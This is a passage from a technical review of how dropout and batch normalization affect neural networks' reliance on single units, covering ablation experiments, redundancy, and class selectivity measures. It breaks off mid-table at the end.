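To test the argument, Morcos and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with dropout fractions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, some on the true labels and some on fully shuffled ones. Each network had two hidden layers of 2,048 units. Training lasted 5,000 passes through the data, compared with 640 for their other MNIST networks.

All the networks lost very little training accuracy until the share of units removed reached the dropout fraction used in training. Soon after that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels began to lose accuracy, much faster than those trained on true labels. The networks trained on true labels were about equally robust whatever their dropout fraction.

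The results for shuffled labels are what the copying argument predicts, although Morcos and colleagues did not look for the copies. With true labels, if dropout determined how many copies the networks made, the one trained with a dropout fraction of 0.3 should have withstood more ablation than the one trained with 0.1, but it did not. The robustness of these networks probably came from something else, such as wide margins or redundancy that develops without dropout.

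The comparison does not include a network of the same size and training length without dropout, so it shows how robustness varies with the dropout fraction but not how much robustness dropout adds. The networks trained on shuffled labels also reached worse solutions at higher dropout fractions, so narrower margins could again explain part of their fragility.

Ablation also differs slightly from dropout in that it lacks the rescaling that keeps the next layer's average input the same. Removing 30 percent of a layer's units therefore lowers that input to 70 percent of its normal value. This evidently did little harm up to the dropout fraction, but it could contribute to the drop in accuracy when more units are removed.

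### Discouraging memorization and discouraging reliance

Morcos and colleagues found that networks with dropout took longer to fit shuffled labels and fitted them less well as the dropout fraction rose. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues had already reported a similar effect in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017). They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, varying the strength of regularizers such as dropout, weight decay and noise added to the inputs or hidden units. For each setting, they compared a network's fit to random labels with the performance on held-out images of a network trained on true labels. Dropout was the most effective at limiting memorization without harming learning on real data, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading inputs.

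Dropout slows memorization but doesn't prevent it. In *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017) applied dropout of 0.5 to the fully connected layers of networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the networks still fitted random labels. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that a large network can also overfit a very small dataset with true labels, despite the noise that dropout adds. They trained a network with 4,096 hidden units on between 100 and 50,000 MNIST images, dropping half the hidden units at each step. With 100 or 500 images, dropout didn't improve results on test images. The benefit grew with more data, up to a point, and then shrank.

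Memorization and reliance on single units are separate properties of a network. On true or partly shuffled labels, dropout could reduce this reliance indirectly, by leading training to a solution that memorizes less. Fully shuffled labels rule this out because a network can fit them only by memorizing, so the ablation curve shows how robustly dropout made the network store what it memorized. On MNIST, networks trained with dropout on these labels were robust to ablation up to the dropout fraction, but not much beyond it.

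*Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (2025) offers one reason why dropout might hamper memorization. It analyses a simple mathematical model in which hidden units learn a rule from answers that contain random noise. Without dropout, two units train on the same examples together and pick up similar errors. With dropout, each unit often trains without the other, so their errors are more independent. If the next layer averages two units whose errors have the same variance, the variance halves when the errors are independent but doesn't change when they are identical. Dropout also makes the units learn the rule more slowly, because each takes part in fewer updates. The best dropout rate increases with the amount of noise in the answers.

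In this model, dropout makes what the units memorize less alike, whereas the copying argument requires it to become more alike. The two do not directly conflict, because the model contains a rule that the units can share and fully shuffled labels do not. A network trained on such labels has only noise to fit, and it can keep fitting that noise under dropout only by storing it in more than one place.

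### Removable and repeated units

Redundancy can mean that a network can do without a unit, or that other units carry the same signal. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) measured the two separately in *Frivolous Units*. They call a unit "prunable" if the network can lose it without a significant change in output, and "redundant" if its activation is a weighted sum of the activations of other units in its layer.

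A unit can be either one without the other. If its outgoing weights are zero, it is removable even if no other unit resembles it. The opposite case is more of a problem for the copying argument. Suppose two units both have activation *u*, and the next layer should receive *θu*. Their outgoing weights could be

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta + b) \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - b)$$

for any number *b*. With *θ* = 1 and *b* = 100, the weights are 50.5 and −49.5, and the layer receives *u* as it should. But if the first unit goes, the layer receives −49.5*u*. The second unit is a perfect copy of the first and gives no protection at all. Copies help only if the next layer uses them in the same direction. Dropout penalizes the cancelling arrangement heavily, because it would fail whenever just one of the two units was off.

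Casper and colleagues trained networks at widths from one quarter to four times the standard width. To count removable units, they removed random units until the network's answer changed for 20 percent of the test images. To count repeated units, they found how many independent directions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in a layer and subtracted that number from the layer's total number of units. Both counts usually more than doubled when the width doubled, so a larger share of the units in wider networks was in principle unnecessary.

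This also happened when the labels were random. The two exceptions were repeated units in Inception networks on ImageNet and removable units in a 56-layer residual network trained on random labels. The second exception is consistent with the finding that memorizing networks tolerate ablation less well. Memorizing networks still generally developed plenty of redundancy as they grew, and Casper and colleagues concluded that redundancy of this kind does not imply generalization.

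Dropout, weight decay and data augmentation had only modest effects on these trends. The size of the random starting weights mattered more. In a convolutional network without a regularizer, small starting weights led to more removable units as the width grew, while large ones led to more repeated units. These counts are not directly comparable with the ablation curves of Morcos and colleagues, because Casper and colleagues removed single positions within a feature map rather than whole maps.

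### Redundancy in wide layers

If a wide layer develops copies without dropout, this could explain why the networks trained on true labels were equally robust at every dropout fraction. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found such copies in the last hidden layer of several networks. They kept a random group of units, set the others to zero, and measured accuracy without retraining. This is cumulative ablation of a single layer, described by the number of units kept instead of the number removed.

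| Dataset | Units in the last hidden layer | Units needed for nearly 100% training accuracy | Share that could be removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even digits | 512 | about 50 | about 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | about 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 | about 80% |

Doimo and colleagues call a group above this critical size a clone. A linear formula could reconstruct the whole layer almost perfectly from the activations in one clone, and the small remaining errors were practically uncorrelated. The clones therefore behave like repeated measurements of the same features, each with its own noise. As the group grew past the critical size, its test error approached that of an ensemble of separately trained networks, and the remaining gap shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of units. The error of an average of independent measurements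 falls at the same rate, which suggests why extra width can improve generalization instead of causing overfitting.

In this case each copy is a whole group of units, and the units in one group need not resemble those in another. The simple calculation with three copies per item doesn't cover this arrangement, in which almost any hundred units can serve as a copy.

Doimo and colleagues point out that the clones formed without dropout, but only with weight decay and only in networks that fitted the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, one network reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the data. Its clones reached it about 20 passes later, and the test error improved slightly in between. On ImageNet, even a layer of 8,192 units had no clones, and half the layer could not perform as well as the full layer. That network still got about 8 percent of its training images wrong.

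Redundancy can also begin much earlier in training. *Shannon observables* (2025) measured how much of the information about the right label was shared by several units in a layer. In networks trained without dropout, this redundancy rose sharply during the first pass through the data in all three hidden layers compared. It was higher in the two deeper layers than in the first. Vulnerability, a companion measure, fell with depth and over training.

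These results make it plausible that the true-label networks of Morcos and colleagues, which had 2,048 units per layer, had more redundancy than any of the three dropout fractions required. That would explain why their curves were similar, but it is a guess, because the clones depended on weight decay and the dataset.

### Protection past the dropout fraction

Sager and colleagues also tried dropout on their networks for addition modulo 31, to compare it with equalizing the gradients. A participation ratio of 1 again means that the outgoing weights are perfectly even, and the area covers random removal of up to 80 percent of the layer.

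| Training | Participation ratio | Area under random-removal curve | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.60 | 0.67 | 5.0 |
| Dropout of 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 5.3 |
| Dropout of 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 6.8 |
| Gradients equalized | 0.99 | 0.77 | 5.2 |

Dropout of only 0.1 spread the computation over nearly the whole layer, and most of the protection it gave must have come after the first tenth of units was removed. That tenth covers one eighth of the curve's range, so accuracy there would have had to rise by more than 90 percentage points on average to produce the whole gain in area, from 0.67 to 0.79. It could not have risen that much, because the standard network already averaged 67 percent over the entire range and did better than that with few units missing. In these networks, dropout therefore reduced reliance past the dropout fraction, contrary to what Morcos and colleagues expected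 of dropout in general. Their own experiment supported that expectation only for networks trained on shuffled labels, whereas the networks here had learned a rule.

Raising the dropout fraction from 0.1 to 0.5 added little robustness, and the fraction had also mattered little on MNIST with true labels. Sager and colleagues infer that this network's robustness to random removal depends on how evenly the outgoing weights are spread, however training achieves it. Networks with equalized gradients were nearly as robust as those with dropout, even though no units were missing during their training. The comparison is harder to interpret at 0.5 because dropout also widened the average margin by about a third.

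A measurement on MNIST seems to contradict this. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) describes a method for finding sets of units that matter jointly to a network's output. These sets became smaller as the dropout rate rose, and the paper calls the resulting representation much less distributed. Its explanation is that when more units are missing during training, the information needed for a prediction has to fit in fewer units.

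The conflict is probably one of vocabulary, because a signal can be "distributed" across five units in two ways. Each unit may carry the whole signal, so that any one of them is enough to read it. Or the signal may be the combined result of all five, none of them useful alone, so that losing any one destroys it. Dropout favours the first arrangement, which fits both what Srivastava and colleagues said about co-adaptation and the even spread of weights that Sager and colleagues measured.

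Redundant copies also use some of a network's capacity. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) studied small networks, with 16 to 128 hidden units, that learned three tasks at once. Each task was to tell whether four particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The researchers estimated how many distinct features each network represented and found that this number fell steadily as the dropout rate rose, by up to 50 percent. They note that one might expect dropout to raise the number, since Marshall and Kirchner showed in 2024 that it spreads features over several units and so leads single units to respond to more than one feature.

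The researchers suggest that if each feature occupies several units, fewer features fit into the layer, and the less essential ones are lost. Consistent with this, the number of features fell sharply in the narrow networks and less in the wider ones. But dropout also makes the tasks harder to learn, which could reduce the number of features even without copying, and this effect would also be largest in small networks. Counting how many units represent each remaining feature would help separate the two explanations.

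## Class selectivity and how batch normalization changes it

Dropout trains a network with some units missing, so it gives some protection against losing them. Batch normalization rescales each unit's values using statistics from the mini-batch and removes no units, but Morcos and colleagues found that it made networks much more tolerant of ablation. They proposed that it does this partly by making individual units less selective for a single class. Their measure of selectivity has some peculiarities that bear on this proposal.

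### The class selectivity index

To score a unit, Morcos and colleagues averaged its activation over the test images of each class. For a feature map, they first averaged over all positions in the map. The class selectivity index then compares the highest class average, μ_max, with the average over all the other classes, μ_−max:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

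ReLU activations are never negative, so the index runs from 0, when every class has the same average activation, to 1, when the unit responds to only one class.

Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class. If *Y* is the class, *T* is the activation and *H* is uncertainty in bits, then

$$I(T;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid T)$$

With ten equally frequent classes, *H*(*Y*) is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The table gives scores for three units on such a dataset, assuming each unit has the same activation for every image in a class.

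| Unit's activation | Selectivity index | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for one class, 0 for the other nine | 1 | 0.47 bits |
| 1 for five classes, 0 for the other five | 0.38 | 1 bit |
| 4 for one class, 1 for the other nine | 0.6 | 0.47 bits |

For the second unit, any of the five active classes can count as the preferred one. Its average activation over the other nine classes is then 4/9, which gives an index of 0.38. Knowing whether this unit is on always halves the number of possible classes, so it provides 1 bit. The first unit identifies the class when it is on, but that happens for only one image in ten. Otherwise it rules out one of the ten classes, which provides 0.15 bits, so the average is only 0.47 bits.

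If training replaced units of the first kind with units of the second, selectivity would fall from 1 to 0.38, while mutual information would more than double.

The index depends only on average activations, while mutual information also depends on how much the activations for different classes overlap. Suppose the third unit, instead of responding steadily, has an activation of 10 on 40 percent of the images in its preferred class and on 10 percent of the other images, and an activation of 0 on the rest. The averages are still 4 and 1, so the index is still 0.6, but the mutual information drops from 0.47 to 0.04 bits.

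Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, define a measure of selectivity that makes the relationship clearer. For each class, they calculate how far the unit's activations for that class differ from its activations in general, in bits:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{T \mid Y=y} \,\|\, P_T\big)$$

Mutual information is the average of this quantity over the classes, and "KL selectivity" is its maximum. The first unit in the table has 3.32 bits for its preferred class and 0.15 for each of the others, while the second has 1 bit for every class. The first unit therefore has higher KL selectivity but lower mutual information.

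Neither kind of score can detect information that units carry only in combination. Amjad and colleagues give an example with two classes and two on-off units, where the class depends on whether exactly one unit is on. Each unit is on equally often for both classes, so it scores zero on all three measures. Yet the two units together determine the class, and losing either one destroys the information.

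### Classes, features and concepts

A unit can be highly selective for something other than a class. A unit that responds only to vertical edges will have a class selectivity index close to zero if vertical edges are about equally common in photographs of frogs, ships and trucks. A wheel detector that is equally active for cars and trucks and inactive for the other eight classes of CIFAR-10 would score 0.8. Morcos and colleagues note that they measured only class selectivity, so their results may not apply to selectivity for features. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, make the same distinction between class and much less abstract properties of an image, such as edge orientation.

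Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, measures a unit's selectivity for concepts using images in which people have marked particular objects, parts, materials or textures. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes the Network Dissection score, calculated for 1,198 concepts, as the overlap between the region where a unit is strongly active and the region where a concept appears. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If a unit's active region covers 100 pixels, a wheel covers 80 and they share 60, the score is 60/120, or 0.5. A unit that responds to the road beneath every car would have a high class selectivity index for cars but a low score for the concept "car", because it is active on the road rather than on the car.

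Bau and colleagues also found that networks with more concept-selective units did better on a separate task of recognizing human actions. This result need not conflict with the idea that selectivity is unhelpful, because, as Morcos and colleagues note, the networks differed in depth and total number of units. If a fixed share of units is concept-selective, a larger network will have more of them and may do better simply because it is larger.

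### High scores for units that do not detect a class

A high class selectivity index does not guarantee that one class stands out. *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019) reports the index for units in AlexNet, an early convolutional network for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It also reports the index recalculated with each unit's second-best class in place of the preferred one.

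| Layer of AlexNet | Mean index, best class | Mean index, second-best class |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 0.491 | 0.464 |
| First fully connected layer | 0.844 | 0.821 |
| Second fully connected layer | 0.848 | 0.831 |

One unit in the second fully connected layer scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. Among the 100 images that activated it most, the most common class was orangutans, with 14 images.

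The number of classes explains much of this. With ten classes, a unit that is equally active for five and inactive for the rest scores 0.38. With 1,000 classes, a unit equally active for only five scores 0.99, because its average activity across the other 999 is only 4/999 of its maximum. Index values from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are therefore not comparable, and a high value on ImageNet means only that a unit has low activity for most classes.

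Gale and colleagues also constructed artificial units to show the index's limitations. A unit that responds only to one of the 100 images in a class scores 1, the same as a unit that responds to all 100. A unit that is strongly active for every class but slightly more so for one scores only 0.06, even if a simple cut-off would separate that class perfectly.

The low score in the last case comes from the unit's high baseline. Adding 5 to every activation of the third unit in the first table changes its averages from 4 and 1 to 9 and 6. The index falls from 0.6 to 0.2, although the unit still carries the same information. Any training method that raises a unit's baseline activation will therefore lower its measured selectivity.

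A follow-up, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), compared more measures on AlexNet, including Network Dissection, and found that their estimates of selectivity diverged. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, found similar disagreement when they applied four common measures to a network trained to recognize both faces and objects. A ratio-based index, which counts a unit as face-selective if it responds about twice as strongly to faces as to other images, selected up to 20 percent of individual positions in the feature maps. The other three, all based on statistical comparisons, selected at most 3 percent. When Lado and Dobs scored whole feature maps instead, one of the three statistical measures selected the most, up to 35 percent. Only the ratio-based index increased clearly from early to late layers.

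Selectivity for object classes has increased with depth more consistently. Morcos and colleagues found this in their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and Gale and colleagues found it in AlexNet with three different measures. It is harder to determine whether a training method raises or lowers selectivity, because the method may change quantities on which the measures differ, such as the baseline.

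### The batch normalization experiment

Morcos and colleagues trained eight convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, four with batch normalization and four without, and ablated each network's feature maps in ten random orders. The networks with batch normalization consistently kept their accuracy through substantially more ablation. Their feature maps also had much lower class selectivity and higher mutual information. Morcos and colleagues concluded that batch normalization discourages feature maps that concentrate on one class and encourages maps that carry information about several.

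A dead feature map, one that is never active, has a class selectivity index of 0. The networks without batch normalization contained such maps alongside many highly selective ones. The dead maps lower the average selectivity of those networks, so leaving them out would make the difference from networks with batch normalization larger.

Dead maps have the opposite effect on mutual information. They carry none, so part of the normalized networks' advantage may come from having fewer dead maps rather than from each map distinguishing more classes. If 30 percent of a layer's maps were dead and the others averaged 0.5 bits, the layer's average would be 0.35 bits. Dead maps could also affect the ablation curves, because a network with fewer active maps may have less redundancy when some of them are removed.

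Zhou and colleagues found a related effect in a version of AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. They added batch normalization to its five convolutional layers and silenced one unit at a time, recording the largest drop in accuracy on any single class. These drops were smaller in every convolutional layer of the normalized network than in the original, although overall accuracy was about the same. Batch normalization can therefore make single units less critical to particular classes without improving accuracy. But the experiment measured the effect of silencing units, so it doesn't show whether their class selectivity index changed or whether such a change caused the smaller drops.

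### A change of threshold

Some of the change in selectivity and mutual information could come from where each unit's ReLU cuts off. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is 1 for every image of the first class, 2 for the second, and so on up to 10. The unit subtracts a threshold from the sum, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. Only the threshold differs between the rows of the table, not the weights.

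| Threshold | Classes that activate the unit | Selectivity index | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 bits |
| 5.5 | 5 | 0.67 | 2.16 bits |
| 0 | 10 | 0.33 | 3.32 bits |

With a threshold of 10 or more, the unit would be dead. Batch normalization subtracts the mean, here 5.5, and then adds a learned shift β, which usually starts at zero. A normalized unit therefore begins in the middle row, and only a large negative β would move it to the top row. Without normalization, nothing keeps a unit's threshold near the middle of its range.

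This would explain why networks without batch normalization have more highly selective maps, more dead maps and less mutual information. It is only a conjecture, since training can change β and real activations vary within a class. A simple check would be to compare how often each map is active in the two kinds of network. If the conjecture is right, batch normalization could lower selectivity without causing a network to learn different features.

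### From lower selectivity to lower reliance

The experiment compared networks trained with and without batch normalization and found that they differed in robustness, selectivity and mutual information. Batch normalization could have changed each of these separately. Leavitt and Morcos later described experiments of this kind as indirect and correlational for that reason. With only four networks of each kind, it is also hard to check whether the less selective networks within a group are more robust.

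Lower selectivity does not necessarily make a network more robust. Suppose a layer has ten on-off units, each of which detects one of ten equally common classes. Removing one unit lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, because only one class depends on it. Four units that are each active for five classes can also distinguish all ten classes, if each class has its own pattern of on and off. But if one of the four is removed, the other three can form only eight patterns, so accuracy falls to 80 percent at best. The units in this second layer are less selective and more informative, as in the normalized networks, but removing one can reduce accuracy more.

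The result changes if both layers have ten units. Ten half-and-half units have 10 bits of mutual information when each is counted separately, but a layer can carry at most 3.32 bits about ten equally frequent classes, so at least 6.7 bits must overlap between units. For the ten class detectors, the separate total is only 4.7 bits and the overlap is 1.4. At the same width, more informative units therefore leave more room for redundancy, which protects against ablation if the next layer can use it.

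Higher mutual information may thus be more relevant to robustness than lower selectivity. Amjad and colleagues provide some evidence for this from fully connected networks. Among their networks trained on CIFAR-10, those with batch normalization were more robust to random ablation. The deeper layers of these networks had higher mutual information, as in the 2018 experiment, but also higher KL selectivity. Amjad and colleagues suggest that redundancy explains the networks' robustness.

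If that result holds more widely, batch normalization can lower reliance without lowering selectivity. But the normalized networks also used dropout, which may account for some of their robustness. The comparison is also limited because KL selectivity differs from the class selectivity index, partly because Amjad and colleagues recorded only whether each ReLU unit was on or off. They report that dividing activations more finely made little difference to how the measures ranked units, but a change in baseline can still affect the two kinds of selectivity differently.

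### Noise from the mini-batch

Another explanation is the noise that batch normalization adds during training, because an image's normalized values depend on the rest of its batch. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018) analysed this noise mathematically in *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization* and concluded that it discourages reliance on single units.

If a unit's values have standard deviation σ over the whole training set, their mean over a batch of *M* independent examples has standard deviation σ/√*M*. This is 0.18σ for a batch of 32 and 0.03σ for a batch of 1,024. In a convolutional layer, the batch mean also averages over positions in the feature map, which reduces this variation further.

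Luo and colleagues showed that, for a single layer of ReLU units, training with this noise is approximately the same as training with fixed averages and an added penalty of ζγ² for each unit. Here γ is the scale that batch normalization learns for the unit. The noise in the batch mean contributes the following part of ζ:

$$\zeta_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{2M} \cdot \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar h_j}}$$

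where *P* is the number of training examples and *h̄ⱼ* is the unit's normalized value for example *j*, before ReLU. The fraction inside the sum lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the unit is more active. If it averages one half, ζ_mean is about 0.008 for a batch of 32 and 0.0002 for a batch of 1,024.

Units with larger outputs therefore receive a larger penalty, which pushes the units towards equal size. Because the penalty depends on the square of γ, it is also smaller when units share a signal. If one unit carries a signal with a scale of 2, the penalty is 4ζ, but if two similar units each carry half of it with a scale of 1, the total is 2ζ. The argument does not involve class selectivity, but the sharing it describes resembles the even spread of outgoing weights that made Sager and colleagues' arithmetic networks more robust to random removal.

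The analysis assumes that the units are independent, and its clearest results are for one layer. Luo and colleagues tested its predictions about regularization on CIFAR-10. With an 18-layer residual network, raising the batch size from 128 to 1,024 lowered accuracy on held-out images, and adding a dropout of 0.1 recovered much of the lost accuracy. In another experiment, the learned values of γ² grew with the batch size, as expected from a weaker penalty. These results support the claim that batch noise acts as a regularizer, but Luo and colleagues did not test whether it makes a network more robust to ablation.

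According to the theory, networks trained with larger batches should rely more on single units, and ablation could test this directly. Morcos and colleagues varied the batch size among the 192 networks in their hyperparameter search, but they reported only the overall correlation between ablation AUC and accuracy. An experimenter would also have to adjust the learning rate, since the best rate usually changes with the batch size.

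Luo and colleagues also find that noise in the batch standard deviation penalizes correlations between units. The redundancy explanation could still hold, because units can be redundant without being exact copies, which are perfectly correlated. For example, four units holding *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* can lose any two without losing information. If *a* and *b* are independent and vary equally, no two of these units have a correlation stronger than about 0.71. Batch normalization might therefore discourage simple copying and still leave plenty of overlap in a layer.

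### Learning rates and clamping to zero

Networks with batch normalization can train with larger learning rates, as Ioffe and Szegedy reported in practice and Luo and colleagues derived for their single-layer model. The 200 networks whose reliance on single directions varied with their generalization also differed in learning rate, so the learning rate could partly explain why normalized networks are more robust.

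Morcos and colleagues do not say whether they trained the networks with and without batch normalization at the same learning rate. Using the same rate would rule out learning rate as a difference between them, but it might suit one kind of network better. Training both kinds at several learning rates and comparing networks with similar training accuracy would be more informative.

The ablation method may also contribute to the difference. Clamping a unit to zero does more damage if the unit is rarely zero. If batch normalization comes before ReLU, with β at zero and the values spread evenly around their mean, a unit outputs zero for half of all images. Without normalization, a unit's weighted sum could have a mean three standard deviations above zero. If the sums were normally distributed, the unit would output zero for about one image in 700, so clamping it to zero would give the next layer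 a value it almost never received during training.

This explanation fits one observation by Morcos and colleagues, who found that clamping to zero harmed performance less than clamping to the mean in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Their convolutional networks used batch normalization unless otherwise stated. In the fully connected networks of Amjad and colleagues, clamping to the mean was slightly less harmful in a few cases.

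The selectivity results count against the idea that batch normalization's advantage comes from clamping feature maps to zero. An index close to 1 means that a ReLU unit's average activation is near zero for every class but one, so its output must be zero or close to it for most images. The networks without batch normalization had many such feature maps, and zero is a common value for these maps. Clamping the less selective maps in the same networks could still do unusual damage. Repeating the ablations with each map clamped to its mean, or to fitted constants like those of Li and Janson, would show whether the advantage depends on the choice of zero.

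### Other normalization layers

Normalization methods that do not use batches could help separate these explanations. Weight normalization divides a unit's incoming weights by their length and multiplies by a learned scale. It controls the size of the signal much as batch normalization does but adds no noise. In Luo and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, it generalized less well than batch normalization, but adding a dropout of 0.2 raised its accuracy from 0.90 to 0.93, close to that of batch normalization. If the reduced reliance on single directions comes from batch noise, networks with weight normalization should be no more robust to ablation than networks without normalization.

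The closest evidence comes from Sager and colleagues' networks for modular addition. Fixing the length of the incoming weights made these networks less robust to random removal, so controlling the size of the weights was not enough by itself to improve robustness. However, these were small networks learning an arithmetic rule, and they lacked the learned scale used in weight normalization.

Layer normalization, which is common in language models, would be harder to interpret. It calculates a mean and standard deviation across a layer's units for one input at a time, so it adds no batch noise either. But it recalculates them after an ablation, and the remaining units' activations may grow to compensate, as Rushing and Nanda found with the final normalization step in language models. A network with layer normalization could therefore seem less reliant on single units even if training had not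 spread its information more widely. Luo and colleagues left layer normalization for later work, along with instance normalization, which normalizes each feature map separately for each image.

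## Whether removing class-selective units does more damage

Batch normalization made networks both less selective and more robust, so a network may not need selective units. Morcos and colleagues tested this by removing units one at a time and comparing the damage with each unit's class selectivity index. Removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. Later experiments mostly found the same for performance averaged over all classes. Researchers disagree about whether that average hides damage to particular classes, and whether removing single units is a good test.

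### The 2018 correlations

The networks had learned true labels, so Morcos and colleagues could measure a unit's importance by how much the test loss rose when they clamped the unit's output to zero. In an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 128 units, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095. If that figure comes from the 256 units of one network, the standard error is about 0.06, so the correlation barely differs from zero. Removing a highly selective unit often had almost no effect.

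In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between a feature map's class selectivity and the damage done by removing it was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. This relationship came mostly from the early layers and was absent in later ones. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective feature maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

Morcos and colleagues also tried mutual information in place of the selectivity index. It too was a poor predictor of the damage from removing a unit, although there seemed to be some relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 networks. They then compared selectivity with the sum of the absolute weights in each filter, which is a good predictor of the damage from removing that filter. If selectivity also predicted damage, the two measures should rise together, but they were unrelated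 in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated in the CIFAR-10 networks.

Based on these results, Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that using them to explain a network might be misleading.

However, part of the result follows from arithmetic alone. A ReLU unit with a selectivity index of 1 outputs zero for every image outside its preferred class, so clamping it to zero changes nothing for those images. With ten equally common classes, removing the unit can lower overall accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, and with 1,000 classes by at most 0.1 points. This limit does not apply to a unit that is active for every class. Test loss has no fixed ceiling, but only images from the preferred class can contribute to its increase. Averaging over all images is therefore biased towards showing more damage from removing unselective units.

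In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a very small network, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, to 94.6 percent test accuracy on MNIST. Removing one first-layer unit reduced accuracy on the digit 1 far more than on any other digit and lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, about as much as a network can lose by failing on one digit in ten. Removing another unit, whose role is harder to interpret, lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, because accuracy on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 fell by more than 80 points each.

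### Damage to single classes

An average can also hide severe damage. Suppose that removing a unit from a ten-class network lowers accuracy on one class by 30 percentage points and raises it by 3 points on each of the other nine. If the classes are equally common, overall accuracy changes by only

$$\frac{-30 + 9 \times 3}{10} = -0.3$$

The accuracy gains on some classes are plausible because the network must choose one class for each image. A unit that responds strongly to beds and weakly to sofas will sometimes make the network label a living room as a bedroom. Removing that unit makes the network misclassify more bedrooms but fewer living rooms.

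Zhou and colleagues found cases of this kind in AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. One unit in the last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In the three layers they plotted, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. But for more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

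Looking only at the worst-hit class exaggerates the damage, since one of 365 classes will always do badly by chance. Each class had 200 test images. If removing a unit changed the network's success on 20 images in each class, with gains and losses equally likely, the worst-hit class would still lose 6 or 7 percentage points of accuracy on average. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed a random direction instead of a unit, by rotating the layer's activation space at random, setting one coordinate to zero, and rotating the space back. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a unit did, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger drops.

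It is less clear whether the selectivity index identifies the units that do this damage. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing units with higher selectivity did less harm to overall accuracy. But it did more harm to the worst-hit class, a relationship they describe as particularly strong. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2018 experiments, found a rank correlation with a magnitude of only about 0.22, which means that one ranking accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

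Selectivity was a fairly poor predictor of how much damage removing a unit would do, but it was more useful for predicting which class would suffer most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on units from three networks, using each unit's selectivity for all 365 classes. For units from two other networks, it correctly predicted the worst-hit class 38 percent of the time.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed sets of units from the last convolutional layer of a 16-layer network trained on the same 365 scene classes. For each class, they measured how accurately the network told it from the others, on a balanced test where guessing gives 50 percent. They ranked units by how much removing each one lowered this accuracy on training images. They then measured the effect of removing sets of them on separate images,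 so that units ranked highly by chance would not inflate the result. The table gives their results for ski resorts.

| Units left in the layer | Ski resort against all other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
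| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Other classes followed the same pattern. Removing a class's 20 most important units left an average accuracy of 53.0 percent on that class, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

This is good evidence that each class depends on a small part of the layer, but those units cannot all be specific to one class. There are 365 classes with 20 important units each, but only 512 units, so the average unit is among the top 20 for about 14 classes. Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes matched recognizable concepts better than those important to one class or none. A snow detector, for example, helps with several kinds of scene. Because the researchers chose units by how much damage removing them caused, rather than by class selectivity,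 their experiment supports the study of single units more than it supports the selectivity index.

### Harm to one category and gains for the rest

The most direct support for the 2018 result comes from Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*. They removed each of the 4,096 units in two fully connected layers of AlexNet and of VGG-19, a deeper network, both trained on ImageNet. They measured selectivity with nearly the same index as the 2018 study and with sparseness, which is 1 for a unit that responds to only one image and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all images. The table gives the Spearman correlations between each measure and the rise in loss after removal.

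| Layer | Selectivity index | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|
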